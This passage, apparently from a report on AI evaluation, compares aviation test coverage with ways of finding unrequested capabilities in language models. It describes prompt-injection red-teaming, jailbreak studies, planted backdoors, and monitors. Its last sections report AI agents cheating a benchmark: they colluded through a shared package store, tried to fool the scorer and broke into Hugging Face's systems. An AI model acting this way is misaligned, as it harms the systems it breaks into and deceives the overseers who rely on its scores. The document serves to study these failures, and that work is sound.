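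But prompt coverage cannot find a function that nobody requested. If the program also sent n and m to a stranger's website, the three tests would still cover the three requirements, and the score would be 100%. Chilenski and Kurtz picture the requirements and the program as two overlapping shapes. Prompt coverage examines the requirements and helps to find those that the program fails to meet, but unrequested functions lie in the part of the program outside the requirements.

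Coverage analysis might still be useful for a list of feared harms. Developers could split the Critical threshold into its phrases and ask which test covers each one. The browser trial covers "without human intervention". A test that covers "many" would be harder to find, and the Safety Advisory Group could have discussed that gap. This would improve the testing of the listed harms but would not add new ones to the list.

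### Searching without a list

To find a capability that nobody feared, somebody or something has to choose tasks without starting from a harm.

One approach is to have a model invent the tasks. In automated capability discovery, one model proposes a task, the model under study attempts it, and a judge, which may also be a model, grades the attempt. The first model then uses the result to choose its next task. It might start with translating a recipe into Morse code and, if the attempt succeeds, go on to hiding one message inside another. This could reveal an ability that no tester had listed.

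The search has no natural end, but developers can stop when the budget runs out or when new tasks begin to resemble old ones. Under the second rule, the search may end only because the proposing model can't produce different tasks. The two models may have been trained on similar texts, so they could share the same blind spots. The judge must also be able to recognise success, which is harder for a new chemical process than for a chess problem.

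Automated red-teaming looks similar, but its search is narrower. OpenAI's attacker model, GPT-Red, generates ways to make another model misbehave. In one test, it hides instructions in outside material, such as a web page, to divert the model from its user's request. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, compared with 96.23% before. GPT-Red can choose any method to pursue the goal people have set for it. It may therefore find an unexpected way to cause a known harm, but it doesn't look for harms that nobody has named. It usually stops after a fixed number of attempts.

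A second approach compares two models on existing text, so it needs no invented tasks. In *BEHAVIORBOX*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for kinds of text that one model predicts better than the other. They took about 80 million words from websites, books, code and other sources. For each word, they recorded 768 numbers that describe its meaning and context, plus the probability that each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder then sorted these records into 3,000 features.

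The researchers kept a feature only if the models clearly differed on the words that activated it most. The typical difference in probability had to exceed 0.1, or one probability had to be more than about 2.7 times the other. The second condition is for rare words, such as an archaic spelling. If one model gives it a probability of 0.003 and the other gives it 0.001, the difference is tiny but the ratio is 3, so the feature stays. A language model then named the features, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad names.

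Larger models were better at archaic spelling and dialect, and models trained for chat were better at dialogue. The method also found differences between models that predict text about equally well overall. One feature covered only the word "were" in phrases like "if you were".

This comparison needs only the probabilities that the models give to words, whereas the crosscoder needs their internal activations. It also has a definite end, because the text and the number of features are fixed in advance. But it could reveal that a new model had become good at writing exploits only if the 80 million words included exploits, and it would never reveal an ability that both models share. It also measures only how the models predict words. A model may predict a word in a text about lock-picking without being able to explain how to open a lock, so a tester would still have to turn each interesting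 feature into a task.

An **auditing agent** is an AI system that receives a model or the records of an experiment and has to find out whether something is wrong, without being told what. OpenAI includes six such tasks in a test of research skills. In each, the agent has to rediscover a misbehaving model or a faulty training environment that OpenAI's researchers found in a real experiment. Astra scored 78% on the whole test, but most of the test is ordinary debugging, so we can't tell from this score how good it is at auditing.

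Old problems are useful for testing an agent because somebody already knows the answer, but they show only how well it finds the kind of problem that people have already found. In a real audit, nobody knows the answer, so the agent stops when it has something to report or its budget runs out. An empty report might mean that there was nothing to find or that the agent looked in the wrong place, as a later section discusses.

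Finally, developers can watch what happens when people use the model, because users bring problems that test designers might not think of. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' programming tasks, monitoring software flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Similar software now monitors Astra whenever it uses tools for customers. This search continues for as long as the model is in service, so it needs no stopping rule, but it may reveal a dangerous ability only after somebody has used that ability.

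The monitoring software also looks for particular kinds of trouble, mainly misuse and unauthorised actions, so it may not flag a surprising but apparently legitimate skill. Reading the transcripts can reveal more. In a biology test, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target, without knowing how many there were. OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and discovered that some versions of the model had noticed the words "single_true" in a technical setting and inferred that there was only one, an inference that no scoring rule would have revealed.

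Accidents can also suggest new tasks. While working on ExploitGym, some of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. The new test belongs in the forward matrix, but OpenAI added it only after the break-in.

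### Does the search have to be complete?

A defender of the hazard-led approach could reply that it never needed a complete list of capabilities. In the oven example, the assessors fear that the oven will heat with the door open. They could open the door, put a detector in front of the oven and press every pair of buttons. With ten buttons there are 45 pairs, so they would find the secret routine within minutes, without reading any code. They would miss a routine that blinks a light when someone presses three buttons, but that wouldn't matter.

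A test of an outcome can catch a model's unknown abilities, as long as they lead to a known harm. OpenAI's three cyber scenarios all depend on finding and exploiting flaws, so one good test of that ability provides evidence about all three. In the browser trial, the experts set only the goal and left the method to Astra. If the model had an unknown talent that helps in breaking into browsers, the trial could have revealed it.

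This is a good argument for testing for the outcome itself, and it shows that nobody needs to list every capability. It works less well when testers can't produce the outcome safely. They can let a model attack a browser in a laboratory, but not start an epidemic. So they test steps towards an epidemic, such as predicting which animal cells a bat virus can enter, and to choose those steps they have to know how one could come about. OpenAI's first criterion requires a description of such a path from the capability to the harm. The list of paths may be incomplete even if "thousands of deaths" covers every catastrophe we care about.

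Aviation combines such a list with analysis of the code. Safety assessors work forward from the failures they can imagine, while coverage analysis and the backward trace start from the code that exists, so each approach can catch something the other misses. For a general-purpose model, the first approach is well developed, but the second consists of the searches described in the previous section, none of which can show that it is complete.

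Those searches could still test whether the list of threat models is complete. Suppose a company ran automated discovery and analysed real use for six months, and its reviewers compared every worrying ability they found with the approved threat models. If they found 40 such abilities and all fitted an existing threat model, the company would have some reason to trust its list. If five did not fit, the list would be incomplete, and each of the five would need an explanation, as does a line of code that no test exercises.

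## Does exercising a part reveal a function nobody asked for?

Coverage analysis assumes that a function nobody requested will leave some part of the program idle during requirements-based tests. Researchers have measured what coverage finds in practice, first in code and then in neural networks.

### A satellite's control software

Companies rarely publish their test results, so for years people in aviation argued about MC/DC with almost no data. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) tested the program that keeps HETE-2, a small MIT science satellite, pointing in the right direction. The program had about 6,000 lines of code, and a failure could have meant losing the satellite. They ran tests based on the specification, measured MC/DC coverage, then wrote more tests to close the gaps. Measuring coverage and designing the additional tests took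 about 40% of the total testing time.

The additional tests revealed errors the first tests had missed. If one sun sensor had a communication error, the program threw away the data from all of them. This made sense for a brief interruption, but a permanently broken sensor would have left the satellite without any sun readings. In another test, an incorrect magnetometer value made the program crash.

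A third error involved the solar paddles. An early version of the program stored their state as 0 for folded and 1 for deployed. Programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so four deployed paddles gave the number 15, but parts of the program still checked for a 1. After deployment, the program therefore used the figures for a satellite with folded paddles. The two sets of figures were so similar that the simulated satellite behaved normally, but the coverage report showed that the branch for deployed paddles had never run.

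The gaps also exposed functions that weren't in the specification. The program checked whether its clock had jumped backwards, and it set its commands to zero if the sensor data were too old. If the voltage reading was below 1 volt or above 100, the program treated the reading as wrong and used 28 volts instead. No test based on the specification could have targeted these checks. In DO-178C's terms, each gap came from a missing requirement. A safety assessor might have wanted to know what happens if the voltage really has collapsed.

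The program could also switch directly from mode 2, an early stage of stabilising the satellite, to mode 8, its normal night-time operation. The specification didn't include this switch. The switch had never happened in the tests because it depended on the faulty paddle check, so a programmer who corrected the check would probably have activated it unknowingly.

In this documented case, coverage analysis exposed unrequested functions, but the programmers seem to have wanted all of them. Dupuy and Leveson treat the switch between modes as an error in the specification, not in the code. They also found a function that nothing called and some unreachable code, which they removed. They found nothing like the oven's two-button routine, which works, is dangerous and doesn't belong in the product.

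This success came partly from the weakness of the first tests, which had not simulated any sensor errors. A more thorough tester might have made the clock jump backwards as a robustness test. The clock check would then have run, and the coverage report would have had no gap to reveal that the check was missing from the specification.

MC/DC also contributed less than the list of findings suggests. Only 11% of the program's decisions had more than one condition, and for the rest MC/DC is the same as decision coverage. Only one of the problems required MC/DC to detect, and that problem would have caused no damage. Dupuy and Leveson still argue for the stricter criterion. The paddle error was in a decision similar to the one with that problem, and decision coverage could catch it only because its decision used "or" where the other used "and".

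### The same logic in one line or two

Simple decisions made the satellite's program easy to cover, but they can also make MC/DC less informative. Suppose that the programmer of the cockpit horn lets the service input stand in for low altitude:

horn := (low or service) and gear_up

Another programmer writes the same logic in two lines:

alarm := low or service

horn := alarm and gear_up

Both versions always give the same result. The requirement is still that the horn sounds when the aircraft is low with its gear up, and the testers run three tests.

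| low | gear_up | service | alarm | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | sounds |
| false | true | false | false | silent |
| false | false | true | true | silent |

All three results agree with the requirement. In the two-line version, the tests also satisfy MC/DC. The second and third tests show that "service" can change "alarm", which is all that MC/DC requires for the first line. The first and second show that "alarm" can change the horn, and the first and third show that "gear_up" can too.

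In the one-line version, the tests must show that "service" can change whether the horn sounds. It was on only in the third test, when the gear was down and the horn would have stayed silent anyway, so the report shows a gap. To close it, the testers have to try a high aircraft with its gear up and the service input on. The horn then sounds, which no requirement specifies. Splitting the line in two was enough to hide this unrequested function from the coverage report.

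Gay, Rajan and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, measured how much this matters in practice. They took four real avionics systems and made two versions of each, one with long decisions and one with at most a single "and" or "or" per decision. For each version, they automatically generated tests that satisfied MC/DC, then ran them on hundreds or thousands of mutants, which are copies of the system with a small deliberate error.

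The long version needed between 2 and 17 times as many tests, and in the most extreme case those tests found about 46 times as many errors. Tests generated for the short version covered only 13% to 68% of the long one. Gay and colleagues warn that developers have a financial incentive to write short decisions, which need fewer tests to satisfy the same criterion. They recommend measuring MC/DC on the long version, even if the aircraft uses the short one.

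A defender of MC/DC could object that it is meant to judge requirements-based tests, not to find errors, and that generating tests from the code is a different use of it. Tests written from the requirements might have found many of the same errors in both versions. Gay and colleagues would answer that a coverage measure is useful only to the extent that the tests satisfying it detect faults.

The objection has some force against the error counts, but it doesn't explain the coverage figures. The same set of tests can score 100% MC/DC on one program and 13% on another that behaves identically, whereas a measure of how thorough the tests are should give both programs about the same score. An engineer who sees a report of 100% coverage needs to know how the programmer divided up the logic before deciding how much to rely on it.

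### Image networks, 2017 to 2022

A neural network leaves even more room for choice, because no programmer has divided it into meaningful parts. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) reports that testers can still find unusual inputs that produce wrong results after neuron coverage has reached 100%. Full coverage can be harder to reach than the finding about 25 random images suggests. In *DeepXplore*'s experiments, 10,000 images covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in three digit-recognition networks, while the test set for a network that examines PDF files covered all of that network's neurons.

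In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues took up these doubts in a paper titled *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* Supporters of the coverage measures had found that adding adversarial images to a test set raised its coverage, which suggested that coverage responds to errors.

In *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) suspected that any additional images would have had this effect. They started with 5,000 ordinary images and measured k-multisection coverage.

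| Test set | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial images | 63.83% |
| The same, plus 5,000 more ordinary images | 64.50% |

Ordinary images raised the coverage slightly more than adversarial ones, so the earlier experiment had shown only that larger test sets cover more.

Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size. For nine combinations of a network and a dataset, they mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions and made 500 test sets of each size. For the five neuron measures they studied, the sets with more adversarial inputs generally did not have higher coverage, as they should have if coverage responds to errors. With ordinary inputs alone, coverage had no significant correlation with the share of wrong answers in about three quarters of the cases, and at most a weak one in the rest. Sign-sign coverage,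 the measure closest to MC/DC, took too long to compute for the main study.

A measure that compares the activations for each test input with those for the training data did better. It doesn't count parts, and its value is higher the more unusual the activations are. One version correlated at least moderately with the share of errors for more than half of the combinations. This makes sense for the fan network, which gives impossible speeds when readings are above the range it was trained on. But such a measure only shows that an input is unfamiliar, and an unrequested function may respond to familiar inputs.

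### Language models under attack

Most of these experiments used networks that recognise images and have a fixed list of possible answers. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, looked at something closer to an unwanted capability. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. They started with 1,500 ordinary prompts, added 500 of another kind, and measured how much neuron coverage grew. The averages for four language models were:

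| Added prompts | Growth in attention layers | Growth in the other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary prompts | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Harmful requests without a disguise | 6.2% | 2.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In the attention layers, which combine information from different words of the prompt, jailbreaks raised coverage nearly five times as much as paraphrases did. The researchers also built a detector that uses the activations to tell ordinary prompts from jailbreaks, and it was right 93.61% of the time on average.

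Two of the four models had no safety training, so there were no refusals to get around, yet one of them showed the largest growth, 24%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that in such models the unusual wording of the jailbreaks or the greater variety of the answers could account for the difference. A harmless prompt with equally strange wording might have had a similar effect, so the growth does not establish that the jailbreaks activated neurons belonging to a forbidden function.

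They also had to leave out several measures for practical reasons. Storing the activations for 8,000 prompts took 5.2 terabytes. Boundary coverage, which led us to the fan's negative speeds, requires knowing each neuron's range over the training data. Finding those ranges for a large language model would take far too long.

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) did include boundary coverage in *Antidote or Placebo?*, because they used models of up to seven billion weights that they had trained further for particular tasks. They also separated inputs that reveal errors from inputs that are only new. In a task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't change the model's answer, so the altered question is only noise, while misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" does change the answer and so reveals an error.

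Ren and colleagues added 5,000 noisy texts to 5,000 originals and measured the coverage, then repeated this with 5,000 texts that produced errors. They used seven measures, counting a variant of NLC separately. (The abstract gives six, presumably because it doesn't count the variant.) On average, the error-producing texts raised coverage by only about 0.3 percentage points more than the noisy ones (0.32% in the summary, 0.28% in the detailed results). In models of the kind behind ChatGPT, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 points with noise and 22.1 points with errors.

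So nearly all the growth in coverage came from new texts, whether or not they revealed anything wrong. This is discouraging for an engineer who investigates gaps, because a gap that a misspelled text can close is unlikely to contain a function that anybody needs to know about.

Coverage was better at measuring variety. On classification tasks, it was higher for varied sets of texts than for sets of small variations on a few texts in 26 of 33 cases. In another experiment, the researchers doubled a test set by adding either more texts from the same category or texts from a second category. In 30 of 33 cases, coverage was lowest for the original set and highest for the set with two categories.

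Coverage also helped a program search for errors. The program made random changes to 1,000 texts until it had 10,000 new ones, and 1,589 of these produced wrong answers. When it kept and built on changes that raised any of three coverage measures, the number rose to 2,045 of 10,000. This raised the error rate by 4.56 percentage points and the number of errors by 29%. The paper's introduction gives 3.35%, but its results support the higher figure. When neuron coverage alone guided the search, the program found only 15 additional errors.

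### Wrong answers and unrequested functions

These experiments measure whether coverage responds to errors, not whether it reveals unrequested functions. A program that sorts news into four categories can put a story in the wrong one, but it can only sort. Conversely, a language model that writes a working computer virus when a user asks for one may not have made an error, even though no developer requested that ability.

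Even the jailbreak experiment doesn't fill this gap, because Zhou and colleagues already had the harmful requests and added them to the test set. An engineer using coverage to find an unrequested function has only the tests for requested functions, and must notice from those that something is missing.

The result for categories offers some hope of detecting unrequested abilities. If texts from a new category raise coverage, tests without that category must have left something uncovered. A model's ability to write viruses might therefore leave a gap in tests about recipes and tax forms. But until someone supplies the new texts, the engineer sees only a long list of neurons that were never especially active. A few spelling mistakes in the test texts would probably be enough to cover most of these neurons, and the list doesn't show which ones belong to the missing category.

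A satellite programmer could read the unexercised clock check and understand within minutes what it was for. Coverage was useful there because it found a gap that people could understand. In a neural network, features are the best candidates for such readable gaps.

### What a dictionary of features leaves out

Feature coverage misses whatever the dictionary leaves out. For example, some text might give the two neurons with the directions (2, 1) for cooking and (1, 2) for chess the activations (4.1, 2.3). The autoencoder describes this as two units of cooking and no chess, which gives (4, 2) and leaves a remainder of (0.1, 0.3).

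No feature describes this remainder. It could be meaningless noise, or it could be the trace of a function that the dictionary lacks.

The share of a model's activity that a dictionary leaves unexplained is a poor guide to how many rare functions it leaves out. Suppose that a dictionary describes everything perfectly except one function, which is active in one text in a million. Even if the autoencoder loses all the activations for that text, it loses only about a millionth of the total. Rare functions are also the ones that ordinary tests are most likely to miss.

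*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of such dictionaries. It describes an experiment on artificial data generated from 128 known features, so researchers could count how many an autoencoder found. One common type, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input, found 98.4% of the known features when that number was 20, but only 23.4% when it was 50. Another type, which relies on assumptions about how often features occur, found all 128 when the assumptions covered the true range, but only 3.9%, or about five features, when they didn't.

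Nobody knows the right settings or the true list of features for a real language model, so nobody can tell from the dictionary alone whether it resembles the successful case or the one with five features. The artificial data were also much simpler than a language model's activations, so these percentages shouldn't be taken as estimates for real dictionaries.

A feature can also stay inactive even when the information it describes is present. Suppose a dictionary has a general feature for chemistry and a specific one for mixing bleach and ammonia. The specific feature may also carry the information about chemistry, so the general one stays at zero in a text about cleaning products. The coverage report would then show chemistry as a gap even though the tests included it. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature is not evidence that the information is absent.

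Clear descriptions don't prove that a dictionary is sound, either. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing because their weights were random. In several settings, the resulting features scored similarly to those from trained models on common measures of interpretability. A reviewer could therefore give many features plausible names without learning anything about the model's abilities.

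Another check is to train two dictionaries on the same model and see whether the same features recur. If they don't, tests that cover every feature in one dictionary may leave gaps in the other, just as the three horn tests fully cover the two-line version but not the one-line version. If they do, the coverage report depends less on chance differences between training runs. But Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence doesn't confirm what the features mean. Two dictionaries trained on the same texts could also miss the same function if those texts rarely trigger it.

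### Switching a feature on and off

MC/DC requires evidence that a condition makes a difference on its own, and researchers can attempt something similar with features. They change the value of one feature while the model is running and see whether the output changes. Let h be the model's original activations, z the list of feature values, z′ the list after the change, and D the table of feature directions. The new activations are:

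h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

In our example, the formula switches off the cooking feature by subtracting (4, 2) from (4.1, 2.3), which leaves the remainder, (0.1, 0.3). If the researchers rebuilt the activations from the features alone, they would get (0, 0) and couldn't tell whether a change in the output came from the missing feature or the missing remainder.

Changing a model's output by editing a feature doesn't prove that the model normally uses that feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which researchers edited a direction that combined two parts. One part carried information about a concept but had no connection to the output. The other could affect the output but was normally inactive. The edit passed information from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer through a route it had not been using.

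If a model has two routes to the same answer, switching off one may change nothing, even though the model uses both. In a program, MC/DC deals with this by holding the other conditions at values that let the tested one change the result. An engineer can find those values by reading the line of code, but nobody has an equally complete list of the routes through a language model.

For the service input, the right test proved that the word mattered and showed what it did. Editing a feature gives weaker evidence, because real prompts may never produce the edited activations. The edit can suggest what the feature does, but a tester would then have to find a prompt that makes the unedited model do the same thing.

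### Looking for a planted function

The most direct way to test any of these methods is to plant something in a model and look for it. In an auditing exercise, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other teams try to find out what it is. Auditors have found planted objectives this way, in some cases with help from sparse autoencoders. This shows that searching inside a model can lead to something its developers never wrote in a public specification.

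But the auditors know there is something to find. A planted objective may also influence many of the model's answers, whereas an unrequested capability may stay hidden until someone asks for it.

Success in such an exercise doesn't yet show that coverage works, because auditors can search a dictionary for suspicious names, or read the model's answers, without asking which features a set of tests failed to activate. To test coverage, the organisers could give the auditors only the tests for requested functions and the list of features that stayed inactive. If the tests activated 20,000 of a dictionary's 32,000 features, the auditors would have 12,000 left to examine, which would take about 1,000 hours. By repeating this with 50 different planted functions, the organisers could count how many left a recognisable trace among the inactive features. They could then answer for features the question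 that Dupuy and Leveson began to answer for code.

Even a high score would not rule out every hidden function. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant a function in certain kinds of network so that no practical method can detect it, even with full access to the weights. The proof concerns functions planted deliberately and doesn't suggest that ordinary training produces them. But a developer who receives a model from someone else cannot rely on inspection alone, however good the coverage unit.

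## Can a capability that no test showed be taken as absent?

The word "service" in the cockpit horn's code never affected the result of a test, so the coverage report showed a gap at that word. A language model's test report shows no such gaps. If testers never ask about lock-picking, the report looks the same whether the model can explain it in detail or not at all.

So developers have to infer a capability's absence from tests that didn't find it. How far they can trust this inference depends on what they claim. Statistics can support the claim that a model doesn't do something in ordinary use, since that is about how often it happens. To claim that the model can't do it, testers also have to show that they tried hard enough to bring the capability out, because this claim is about the model's best attempt.

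### A thousand clean tests

Suppose that the airline's maintenance assistant answers 1,000 test questions without once giving dangerous instructions. Let p be the probability of a dangerous answer to any one question. The probability of 1,000 safe answers in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. If p were 0.3%, that would be about 5%, and for any larger p it would be lower still. The airline can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.3%. For n tests without a dangerous answer, the limit comes from:

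(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise read too much into a complication rate of zero. The paper gives the rule for samples larger than 30.

At a rate of 0.3%, a million uses would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers. To lower the limit to one in a million, the airline would need three million clean tests. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in a million uses would be 63%.

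Like the guarantee for the camera system's error rate, the rule holds only if the tests are independent and use a random sample of the questions people will ask. A thousand rewordings of ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten tests. If the testers write tidy questions while mechanics type half a sentence on a phone, the 3/n limit applies only to tidy questions.

It might seem that a large enough test would make up for this. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, explain why it doesn't, using networks that recognise images. Let N be the number of images the network could ever receive and n the number in the test. The expected squared error of the measured accuracy is then:

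E[ρ²] × ((N − 1) / n) × (1 − n/N) × σ²

Here σ² is the variance of the network's accuracy from image to image. The important term is ρ, the correlation between whether an image is in the test and whether the network gets it right. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. But if the people who collected the images tended to pick clear, well-lit ones, which are easier, ρ is positive. With a correlation of only about 0.1, testing half of all possible images is no better than testing 100 random ones. Nobody can calculate ρ from the test alone, because that requires knowing how the network does on the images left out.

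Goldman and Tsotsos allow for exceptions. A hospital could test a network on every X-ray it took in one year and treat these as a random sample of its future X-rays, as long as the X-rays don't change much from year to year. The airline could do the same with last year's questions from its mechanics. The developer of a general-purpose model would have more trouble getting such a sample, since people keep finding new uses for the model. Someone who wants a dangerous answer will also keep rewording the request until it works, and requests chosen this way are far from random.

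### Failure rates too low to test

Even perfect sampling would not be enough for the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for about ten billion hours on average, or more than a million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

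Showing that a program is reliable enough can take impractically long even if testers correct errors and extrapolate from how quickly the failure rate falls. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six corrections. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 corrections, but the remaining errors would be increasingly rare, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

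They found that testing is feasible in one case, when it runs much faster than the system operates. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. This doesn't help with flight controls, which may process ten inputs a second, or help much with a popular language model. Testers can run many copies of the model at once, but users do too, and they send billions of requests a day.

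Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more optimistic, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". These views are compatible with Butler and Finelli's, which concerns extremely low failure rates. A modest claim may be enough for a maintenance assistant. For flight controls, engineers can supplement tests with evidence from traces and coverage, but the developers of a language model have no such evidence.

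### Forecasts from near misses

The 3/n rule uses only the fact that every test came out clean. But a model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 99 times and comply on the hundredth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict what will happen at a larger scale. They call the probability that a prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Their method works like this:

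1. Choose a behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a certain poison, and collect prompts that might produce it.
2. Estimate p for each prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to give a particular answer.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest p and convert each value to a score, −ln(−ln p).
4. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the number of prompts it takes, on average, to find one that high. In theory, the points for the most successful prompts should lie close to a straight line.
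5. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose that testers have tried 1,000 prompts and measured the first two rows of this table:

| One prompt in | has a p of at least | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03% | −2.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | −1.39 |
| 10,000 | 14% (forecast) | −0.69 |
| 100,000 | 37% (forecast) | 0 |

If the testers had taken only one answer per prompt, they would most likely have seen 1,000 refusals. Yet the best of 100,000 prompts is forecast to work more than a third of the time.

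Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, some as small as 100 prompts, this fell to 72%. Even a forecast that accurate leaves a wide range, since 1% could mean a true value anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The forecast was too low about a third of the time, which is the more dangerous error.

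To save computing time, most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller trial, the researchers sampled whole answers and looked for a key word. The method then predicted correctly in 75% of cases whether the best prompt would work more than half the time.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also predicts the worst case among new prompts. If a share F of prompts stays below a given risk level, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if F is 99.9%, the probability for 1,000 new prompts is 63%. The researchers used 309 questions in 25 wordings each. They estimated the risks on 30% of these prompts and found that the formula gave a reliable approximation for the other 70%.

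In both studies, the test prompts and the new prompts came from the same source, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Researchers must also specify a capability before they can forecast how likely a prompt is to bring it out.

### Did the testers try hard enough?

A model may also have a capability but fail every test of it because the testers used the model badly. They can reduce this risk through elicitation, which means giving the model whatever prompts, tools or extra training bring out its best performance.

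Fine-tuning, a short period of additional training, is one of the stronger methods for finding capabilities that tests missed. If a model fails at a task but succeeds after fine-tuning on a few dozen solved examples, it probably had most of the skill already and learned from the examples when to use it. Researchers can test this method on password-locked models, which they train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Since they know the ability is there, they can check whether fine-tuning recovers it without the password.

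A failed attempt to elicit an ability still proves little if nobody planted that ability in the model. Jones and colleagues point out that a search for the best prompt or training can get stuck or cover the wrong options. It can also turn up behaviour so rare that it would never occur in use.

The same model can score very differently depending on the set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. A program called a harness shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported on the same day in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

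According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested both at several levels of reasoning effort:

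| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra solved nearly all of these games with one harness, but a tester who had only the Standard harness and the low setting would have concluded that the same weights fail at most of them. A bigger budget would not have revealed the mistake, because the 62.7% result cost more (about $26,000) than the 99.9% result (about $19,000).

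OpenAI had already noticed the problem with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with two settings enabled, one that retained its reasoning and one that condensed its conversations.

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it tests models from different companies under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. But to claim that a model can't do something, one needs to test it under the most favourable conditions. Users may find better conditions after release because they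 can keep writing new harnesses, unlike an aircraft's customers, who run the program its makers chose.

A test's result also depends on how long the model is given. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took over the research part of the network in every run it completed, and that the median run took 42.6 hours. If AISI had stopped each run after a day, at least half of these successes would have counted as failures.

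Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had earlier found that the same model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Both findings may be correct, since the targets were different. Zero Energy had no human defenders, AISI had to turn off one of Windows' protections, and a mistake in the router gave the models an easier start than intended. But anyone who had taken Irregular's result to mean that Astra can't break into well-defended networks would have been wrong about Zero Energy.

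### What came to light by accident

Some surprising behaviour in 2026 appeared when tests went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. Two staff members and a contractor from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

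OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, and each was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed signs of one another in a shared store of software packages and turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

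Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that served as proof of success. But they wrongly assumed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained by cheating. Hundreds of them therefore worked on ways to fool it, and one agent handed out many of the assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which METR thinks was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked.

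METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that put their own task at risk. No number of solo tests could have put a limit on this ability, because such tests don't sample what happens when 1,200 agents can talk to each other. METR's account may also be incomplete, since the investigators had to leave much of the reading of over a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents that were often unreliable.

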